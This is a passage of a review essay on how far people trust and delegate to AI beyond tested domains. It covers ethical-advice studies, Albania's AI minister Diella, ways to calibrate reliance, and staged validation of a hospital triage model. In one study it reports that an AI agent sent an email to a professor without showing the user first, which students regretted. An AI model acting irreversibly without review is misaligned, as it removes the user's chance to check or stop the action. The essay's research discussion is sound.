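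Evidence about drugs also stays useful longer than evidence about chatbots. Gabapentin is the same molecule it was in 2001, so each new study adds to what doctors know about it. A developer may replace a chatbot's model within months, and evidence about the old model may then be of little use in judging the new one.

Chatbots can be safer than drugs to test for new uses. A drug has to be given to patients, which is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Having lawyers grade wills written by a chatbot would also take time and money, but the families could be invented, so nobody's inheritance would be at risk. Doctors who prescribe off-label can often say that nobody could afford a proper trial, but a large AI company would find that much harder to claim about wills.

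## Do people give AI authority in areas where it has not been tested?

People can use an AI in an untested area without giving it any authority there. Suppose a woman writing her will asks a chatbot whether it would be fair to leave her house to the sister who looked after her. At this point she is only consulting it. If she leaves the house to that sister because of the answer, she has accepted its advice. If she lets the chatbot choose who inherits the piano, she has delegated one decision. If she lets it decide every month how much money to send her sister, and send it without asking, she has given it standing authority.

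Most experiments are about consulting an AI or taking its advice. Very few offer anyone the chance to grant a permission that lasts.

### Advice on ethical dilemmas

Ethical advice is hard to validate because there is no agreed set of correct answers. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) therefore compared an AI with a respected human adviser. The researchers took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer them. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that its style would not reveal which answers were the AI's.

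The pilot study had 187 participants: 100 people recruited online, 69 MBA students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy. None of them knew which answers were GPT-4's and which were Appiah's. Some participants rated answers for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's answers scored 0.11 points higher on average, which could be due to chance, but the data rule out an advantage for Appiah of more than about a quarter of a point. Other participants saw both answers and picked GPT-4's in 57% of cases. This preference was clear only among the online participants, who picked GPT-4's answer in 60% of cases. The academics and clergy picked it in 56% of cases and the MBA students in 51%, and either result could be due to chance.

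The main experiment had 642 online participants, who each saw five of the dilemmas under one of three conditions.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma alone | Whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| Both answers, labelled by source | Which answer was more useful to the reader | 46.8% |
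| Both answers without labels | Which answer was more useful to the reader | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues think the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% happened because people saw how good the AI's advice was, but they acknowledge that the question also changed. A reader can find the AI's answer more useful and still prefer to take a problem to a person. The evidence for the labels' effect is stronger, because both groups answered the same question about the same texts. Knowing the source lowered the AI's result by about 7 points.

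The article also counts every choice of Appiah's answer as algorithm aversion, so it reports 46.3% aversion among people who saw no labels. Those people had no way to identify the algorithm, so they can't have been avoiding it. Their choices suggest only that they found the two advisers about equally good.

Participants did pay attention to content. In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice. These were less emotional problems, such as whether one may move unattended beach gear. Appiah had given clear instructions, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

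These results can be explained without a halo effect from other domains, because participants could judge the ethical advice itself. But finding the advice useful doesn't show that it was sound. Participants judged the substance and the writing together, as Meincke and colleagues point out, so good prose may have made some answers seem wiser than they were. Participants also didn't have to act on the advice.

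Meincke and colleagues describe three earlier studies with similar results. Howe and colleagues found in 2023 that people rated ChatGPT's advice above that of professional advice columnists. Aharoni and colleagues found in 2024 that people thought GPT-4's moral reasoning was better than that of philosophy undergraduates. Dillion and colleagues found that people considered GPT-4o more trustworthy and more often correct than The Ethicist.

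Other researchers have found distrust of AI. Bigman and Gray (2018) reported that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that consumers object to algorithms that make moral trade-offs, because they expect an algorithm to consider only the consequences.

The two sets of results may be compatible. The favourable studies asked people to judge advice they could read, while the unfavourable ones asked about machines that make decisions. People can learn from a machine's reasons and still not want it to make the final decision. Aydin and Malle found a similar split between how much an AI's legal arguments persuaded people and how much they trusted it morally. But the studies also differ in other ways. According to Meincke and colleagues, the older ones either were hypothetical or gave a recommendation without reasons people could understand, and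 most came before people were used to chatbots.

### Letting an agent act

The 20 students who used the AI agent OpenClaw in the study were told in written scenarios to hand over each task. The study therefore can't show whether they would have chosen to delegate, but it does show how they felt afterwards.

In one task, the agent emailed a professor from a test account without first showing the student the message. All 20 students raised this as a concern, although most thought the email was adequate or good. *Assistant or Actor?* calls this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user regrets an action she would not have authorised, even if the agent did it competently. One student had explicitly told the agent to send the email and still thought it should have stopped for a review.

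The paper argues that students objected because the email was irreversible and another person would see it, not simply because the stakes were high. Its evidence is a higher-stakes task in which the agent checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit. Students' wish to approve the agent's work first averaged 2.40 out of 5 for this task, far lower than for the email. But the agent only identified the right file, which the student would still have had to submit, whereas it took action itself with the email. Students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, so their lower trust may partly reflect worse work.

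At the end, 14 of the 20 participants thought OpenClaw was more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 thought it was riskier. They agreed strongly (4.60 out of 5) that they would prefer to approve important actions. Nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks, but seven would use it for many everyday tasks. Their caution was reasonable, because an agent's skill is not evidence that it will stay within its permissions. All the participants studied computer science, so other users may be less aware of the risks.

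*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked adults about 45 situations in nine areas of life. Participants distinguished between how much of a task the AI should carry out, how closely they wanted to work with it, how far it should lead, and where human authority should remain. Many would let an AI do a large part of the work if they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. A single question about whether someone would "let AI do" a task could therefore make people seem much more willing to give up authority than they are.

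People may not want to keep delegating to an artificial agent even when it does well. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes group experiments in which people delegated their choices to such agents. Delegation benefited the groups, but in one experiment most participants said afterwards they would rather make the choices themselves. The review suggests they may have disliked how unequal the individual gains were.

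### What the public thinks of AI in government

Governments can give an AI authority over people who never chose to use it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,198 people in the UK to read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions, human officials did the work. Others described an AI doing it and explained the benefits. The rest described the AI and its benefits but added a risk: that the government would become dependent on the AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

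Reading about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased people's feeling that they were losing control over government decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.50 on a seven-point scale. When the description included a risk, this feeling rose to about 5.4 and trust fell below its level for human officials. Between 66% and 71% of people then wanted the state to use less AI.

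The increase in trust resembles a halo effect, because efficient routine work improved people's opinion of the government as a whole. But it did not create demand for more AI. Only 23% of those who had read about the benefits wanted the state to use more, compared with 45% of those who had read about human officials. The groups may have meant different things by "more", since one had just read about a government that already used AI. The large effects of reading about the risks also need caution, because the descriptions told people about problems of control and the questionnaire then asked whether they were losing control. Some answers may repeat what people had just read.

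People may not accept an AI in a new area just because it is accurate. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, participants judged proposals to use algorithms in government. Accuracy had the most effect on how efficient they thought a system would be, but whether they found it fair and acceptable depended most on the policy area. They also preferred systems that had a human supervisor and gave people notice, an explanation and a chance to be heard.

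### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, appointed a chatbot called Diella to his cabinet. Diella had started earlier that year as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helped people obtain official documents. Rama said it would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, and the government gave no details of how people would oversee it. The plan seemed to give Diella ongoing authority over public contracts, although its experience was in helping people with paperwork.

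Diella doesn't seem to have received that authority. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that Rama also said the government was not delegating final decisions to it. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, which relays a *New York Times* report, says that in practice Diella helped citizens apply for services and had yet to start assessing bids.

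ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that a year after Diella's appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development and officials had barely finished writing its technical specifications. It adds that the government never named a person who would be legally responsible for Diella's decisions. When the government presented a new procurement system, Rama said that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that Diella's part in the presentation was a video message.

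Rama argued for Diella by calling Albania "a country of cousins", where everyone knows someone, and saying that technology has no friends. He did not base his case on Diella's skill with documents. In Lee and See's terms, he argued from its purpose, not its performance. The appointment is therefore better evidence of distrust in human officials than of a halo effect. Publicity may have mattered too. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the news agency EFE that Diella was little more than a promotional tool, an ordinary electronic service with a human face and a name.

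Having no relatives to favour doesn't make an AI system good at comparing bids for a motorway, and people still have to build and run the system. Prosecutors have since accused managers of the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella to do this. Some Albanians had doubted the idea from the start and commented on social media that even Diella would become corrupt in Albania.

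Governments have given other algorithms much more power without giving them a title. In 2020, British officials used one to produce grades for students whose exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, then abandoned it after widespread criticism. In the Netherlands, a biased algorithm for detecting benefit fraud contributed to false accusations against thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Officials adopted both algorithms because they wanted a quick way to deal with a practical problem, not because people were impressed by how the algorithms did other tasks.

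### Other reasons to hand over a decision

People may give an AI more authority because it is convenient, even if they trust it no more than before. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot gets one train booking in ten wrong, and a wrong booking costs her £2 on average. An unchecked booking then has an expected cost of 20p. If she values the time it takes to check at 50p, she should let the chatbot book without asking her. She might have checked every booking last year, when she trusted it just as much but had more free time.

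In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people were more willing to automate a task if they expected to save money or had already used AI for that task. The link with earlier use could mean that good experience with AI in a domain makes people ready to delegate more within it, which doesn't require trust carrying over from another domain. It could also mean that people who like the idea of automating a task are the first to try it.

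Distrust of human decision makers may lead people to give AI authority, but the evidence is mixed. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, ran an online experiment on decisions about redistributing money between people. Most participants preferred an algorithm to a human decision maker, but worry about human bias did not explain their preference. Politics may matter more when the decision maker is the government. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, in *Ad Machina*, propose that Americans will accept AI decisions more readily when the party they oppose is in power. If so, an election could change support for giving an AI authority without any change in the AI itself.

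Officials might also use an algorithm to avoid blame for hard decisions. In two experiments with three representative US samples, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested how the public assigns blame when a judge follows or rejects an algorithm's advice. They found no support for the effects they expected, which suggests that an algorithm may do little to protect a judge from public blame. Officials could still adopt one in the hope that it will protect them.

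### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied an AI's proven skill in one domain and then measured how much standing authority people gave it in another. Biswas and colleagues came close, but their participants made a new decision on each question, and the assistant's accuracy always depended on the task.

Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv ran an experiment that comes close to testing this question, which King's College London summarises in *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*. They hired more than 1,500 American workers online. An algorithm or a human manager assigned each worker to either a better-paid job, which most wanted, or a worse-paid one. Several days later the workers said whether they would support using algorithms for government decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps.

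In one experiment, having an algorithm as a boss made workers less satisfied and affected their performance, but it did not change their views on government, whether or not they had got the better job. This is some evidence that personal experience with algorithms does not broadly carry over to views on public authority. However, the experiment varied whether the algorithm's decision favoured the worker, not whether the algorithm performed well. It also took place in early 2023, when only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT.

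Some of the workers also read experts' comments about AI. Favourable comments made them 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, but had little effect on their views about parole. General praise for AI may therefore increase support for giving it some kinds of authority. But the comments mentioned qualities directly relevant to government decisions, such as accuracy and consistency, so the workers may have been reasoning from relevant evidence.

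A better test could first have participants use an assistant to correct grammar. The experimenters would randomly set the assistant to be right 60% or 95% of the time and show participants which corrections were right. Participants would then manage a small travel budget and keep whatever they didn't spend. Before seeing how the assistant handled travel, each would choose whether to plan alone, ask it for ideas, let it decide one trip, or let it decide all 20 trips without checking with them. Those who chose the last option could withdraw their permission at any time. The assistant's manner would be the same for everyone.

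Several further comparisons would separate a halo effect from the other explanations.

| What the experimenters would vary | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Whether participants learn that skill at grammar and skill at travel are unrelated in these assistants | Whether people transfer trust even when they have no reason to |
| Whether the travel assistant is the same system or another company's | Whether trust attaches to one system or to AI in general |
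| Whether approving a trip takes a second or a minute | How much authority people grant for convenience |
| Whether the alternative is a human agent with a good or a bad record | How much authority comes from distrust of people |
| Whether participants see test results for travel | Whether direct evidence replaces the impression from grammar |

Telling people that the two skills are unrelated would be especially useful. If those who had used the better grammar assistant still gave it more authority over travel, its skill at grammar could not justify the extra authority.

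The experiment might have to be large. If good grammar raised the share of people who granted full authority from 20% to 30%, an experiment with about 290 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the results from Biswas and colleagues imply a much smaller effect on single decisions, an increase from about 50% to 52%. An experiment would need about 9,800 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting that increase, so a null result from a few hundred people would be only weak evidence that grammar has no effect.

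An AI company could easily test whether people who use a better writing model give more authority to a travel agent. It could randomly assign some new users the better writing model, give everyone the same AI travel agent, and count how many in each group let the agent book without approval.

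## What keeps trust within the tested domain?

A good remedy for misplaced trust lowers trust where a system is unreliable and preserves it where the system works well. Suppose a woman follows 80% of a chatbot's grammar corrections and 80% of its legal advice, although the corrections are much better than the advice. If a warning cuts both figures to 50%, she is more cautious but now rejects many good corrections. If it cuts only the legal figure, to 30%, her trust has become more specific.

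Few experiments directly measure what keeps trust within the tested domain. Most use a single kind of task and compare how often people follow right and wrong advice. They show whether people can tell good answers from bad ones, but that ability may not help people tell a tested domain from an untested one.

### Showing where a system is accurate

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin found that when people couldn't see how well a model performed, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them in cases they felt sure about. Someone who knows punctuation well might therefore rely on a chatbot's legal answers because it agrees with her about commas.

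One remedy is to tell people how accurate an AI is on different kinds of cases. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers plus a note whenever a case belonged to a group on which the AI did badly. The AI was right on 95% of ordinary cases, but on only 40% of cases in one weak group and 20% in another.

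The notes helped most with two similar kinds of woodpecker. On these birds, people who saw the AI's answers without notes did worse than people with no AI, and the notes removed that loss. The notes made no clear difference on the groups of hotel reviews where the AI did poorly, although they could have been very useful there. A review is either real or fake, so when an AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time, but participants don't seem to have used this.

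People with notes were more accurate overall than people without AI on the review and bird tasks. They were not clearly more accurate on any of the three tasks than people who saw only the AI's answers, though the groups of about 25 people may have been too small to detect a moderate benefit. The notes had no clear effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

Developers can give such information only if they know where a system is weak. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents software that finds groups of cases in which people rely on an AI wrongly and describes each group in a plain-language rule. People learn the rules before they start work, and the researchers report that this can make the human-AI team more accurate.

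*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes giving the general public simple reports of how a model is likely to behave, since few people know what a benchmark score of 85% means. But clearer figures may not be enough. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies could help people understand an AI's accuracy without necessarily improving how they relied on it. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing a chatbot's reliability separately for each domain, but they did not test whether this reduces the spread of trust from one domain to another.

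### Warnings, confidence and answering first

*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three remedies in an experiment with 400 Americans. Participants answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in a jar. They then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The table shows how often they switched to GPT-4o's answer on LSAT questions when it differed from their first answer.

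| What participants saw | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice alone | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| The advice and a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| The advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| An argument that implied the answer without stating it | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting words to which the model had given a low probability mostly made people trust the advice less, whether it was good or bad. A low probability can reflect uncertainty about which word to use rather than about the facts. Participants also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate, although it was right just as often.

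The reminder worked best on the LSAT questions, but the evidence for it is weak because each person answered only two of them, and none of the remedies clearly helped people distinguish good advice from bad in the bean-estimation task. Hiding the final estimate in the bean task reduced the share of people who moved at all towards good advice from 91% to 67%, and towards bad advice from 85% to 57%. It also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer.

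A general warning can even do harm. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from the German research centre TRR 318, describes an experiment in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau told some people to question every piece of an AI's advice. The warning hardly changed how people used the advice and tended to make their performance worse. Participants noticed when the AI began to make more mistakes, but their trust didn't fully recover when it improved.

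A warning shown when the task changes could be more useful because it appears only when the old evidence stops applying. The nearest test is a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, described in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025). In that experiment, a short warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. That alone doesn't show that trust became more specific, because people who trusted the model less on everything would also rely on it less when it was wrong.

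Designers could also give each function its own name and appearance to make a change of task more obvious. Separate voices helped keep trust specific in the smart-home experiment, but different colours and shapes didn't for drones.

Stating an AI's confidence in each answer has a similar limit. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) quotes an earlier finding that "trust calibration alone is not sufficient to improve AI-assisted decision making". A user who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs a better one. Links to sources may help more because people can check them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which clickable sources, unlike explanations, helped people accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones.

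Making people answer before they see the advice forces them to think about the question. Bo and colleagues had everyone do this, so their experiment can't show how much it helps. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people followed fewer wrong recommendations when they had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Answering first is also of little use to people who don't know enough to attempt an answer, such as someone who has no idea how to word a will.

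### Does it help to teach people about AI?

Puppart and Aru tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian school students. Half read a brief introduction to ChatGPT, and the rest also read about how it works, its limits and how to use it well. All the students then worked on eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

Students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rejected 37% of the right suggestions, compared with 19%, a difference less likely to be due to chance. On average, each student who read the longer text accepted about 0.3 fewer wrong suggestions and about 0.7 fewer right ones. Rejecting a right suggestion was unusually harmful because the student could no longer choose that answer.

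A longer lesson had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils who used an AI for science problems, some of them two days after a two-hour workshop. The researchers suggested questions for the pupils to put to the AI, and half of these left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor questions and 74% of the good ones, compared with 67% and 79% among the other pupils. The workshop seems to have reduced acceptance of poor questions more than good ones, but the difference between the two reductions could be due to chance.

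These pupils were also better at judging whether the AI's answers were right, and they followed up about twice as often after using a poor question. The workshop's exercises came from other subjects, so the habit of checking seems to have carried over to science. But the school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

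Other evidence links knowledge of AI to behaviour without showing that one causes the other. Mizrak and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI reported checking its answers more. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who knew more began with higher expectations of the assistant but were not reliably more or less likely to delegate to it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with it more than novices did.

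Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of AI. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students who knew more about programming were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice on programming tasks. That result is also only a correlation, and teaching users the subject would ask a lot of them, for example when they use a chatbot for legal advice to avoid paying a lawyer.

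### Systems that decline to answer

A system abstains when it declines to answer or passes the question to a person. The simplest way to make a system abstain is to restrict what people can ask it. If a hospital's software has a button for summarising notes but no text box, nobody can ask it for a diagnosis.

A system with an open text box has to recognise which questions it can't answer correctly. Suppose a chatbot can answer 60 of 100 legal questions correctly and abstains on 40. If it abstains on exactly the 40 it would get wrong, it gives 60 right answers and no wrong ones. If it chooses the 40 at random, it gives about 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Users then lose about 24 right answers, and the rest are no more reliable than if the chatbot had answered everything.

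Unfamiliar questions are especially difficult because a model may have learned to recognise its mistakes only on familiar ones. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict whether they could answer a question. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions there were poorly calibrated.

Later models could abstain more often, though they didn't always do so when they should have. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two of its models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini almost always answered, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. It made far fewer mistakes, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

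A model also needs to notice when a question lacks a necessary fact, such as who will witness a will. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested 20 models on questions with missing information, false assumptions or no known answer. Larger models were little better than smaller ones at declining to answer, and training models to reason made them worse at it. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would need to test its own model on questions outside the validated range.

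### A hospital wants to rank its patients

An organisation can restrict what an AI system does even if its staff trust the system too widely. Suppose a hospital has validated a language model for summarising patients' notes. Doctors compared hundreds of summaries with the original notes and found few mistakes. Managers now want the model to rank emergency patients by how soon a doctor should see them.

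The earlier test shows that the model can find the important facts in a patient's notes. Ranking patients also requires it to predict who will get worse, often from a few lines a nurse typed when the patient arrived. A doctor who doubts a summary can check it against the notes, but a patient whom the model wrongly ranks last may wait for hours before anyone notices the mistake.

The hospital therefore needs to validate the new use separately. It could widen the model's permissions in stages, based only on good results in ranking and not on more good summaries.

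| Stage | What the model may do | What the hospital needs to see before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Rank earlier patients, using only what staff knew when they arrived | It identifies urgent patients at least as well as nurses did |
| Silent trial | Rank current patients without showing staff | It does as well with today's patients and incomplete notes |
| Advice | Show its ranking after a nurse has made one | Fewer dangerous delays than on comparable shifts without it |
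| Limited authority | Move patients up the queue without approval, but never down | Patients whom others overtake don't come to harm |

The first stage need not take long. Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% sure that the model gives a low rank to fewer than 1% of urgent patients. The model would need to rank about 300 urgent patients without such a mistake, because a model with a 1% error rate would have only a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 300 cases. If 200 patients arrive each day and one in 20 is urgent, a month of records would be enough.

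The hospital should produce this evidence because it proposes the new use and has the patients' records. The EU's rules on intended purpose would probably make it responsible too. The developer should disclose known weaknesses and give notice before it changes the model. Someone who gains nothing from the project should set the pass mark before seeing any results.

The hospital has to keep monitoring the model after it goes into use, because patients and the model can both change. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (2022) notes that test data represent the real world imperfectly. Patient records can also make a correct ranking look wrong. If the model puts a very ill patient first and prompt treatment saves her, she may look like someone who could have waited. For an independent comparison, nurses could rank a random sample of patients without seeing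 the model's ranking. If the model began to miss urgent patients, the hospital could move it back to an earlier stage.

### Thousands of uses

Testing every use of a general-purpose system separately might take too long. If a company has 2,000 uses for a chatbot and one person needs four weeks to test each, testing them all would take about 150 years. The developer would replace the model long before then, and employees would miss out on help that is probably good enough while they waited.

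The company can test some uses much less than others. If mistakes in 1,900 of the uses do little harm and are easy to see and undo, as with a first draft of a memo, the company could allow those uses without a formal test and check a sample of the results. It could spend four weeks testing each of 90 more serious uses and six months testing each of the ten most dangerous. A team of 12 could finish that in about a year.

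The decision threshold supports this approach, since a use in which mistakes do little harm requires less certainty. The company could save more time by testing similar uses as a group, but it would have to check that success at one predicts success at the others, because some pairs of tasks in Kearns's data were only weakly correlated.

Someone also has to sort the uses correctly, and a dangerous use can look routine. For example, "help with wording a document" covers both a thank-you note and a will.
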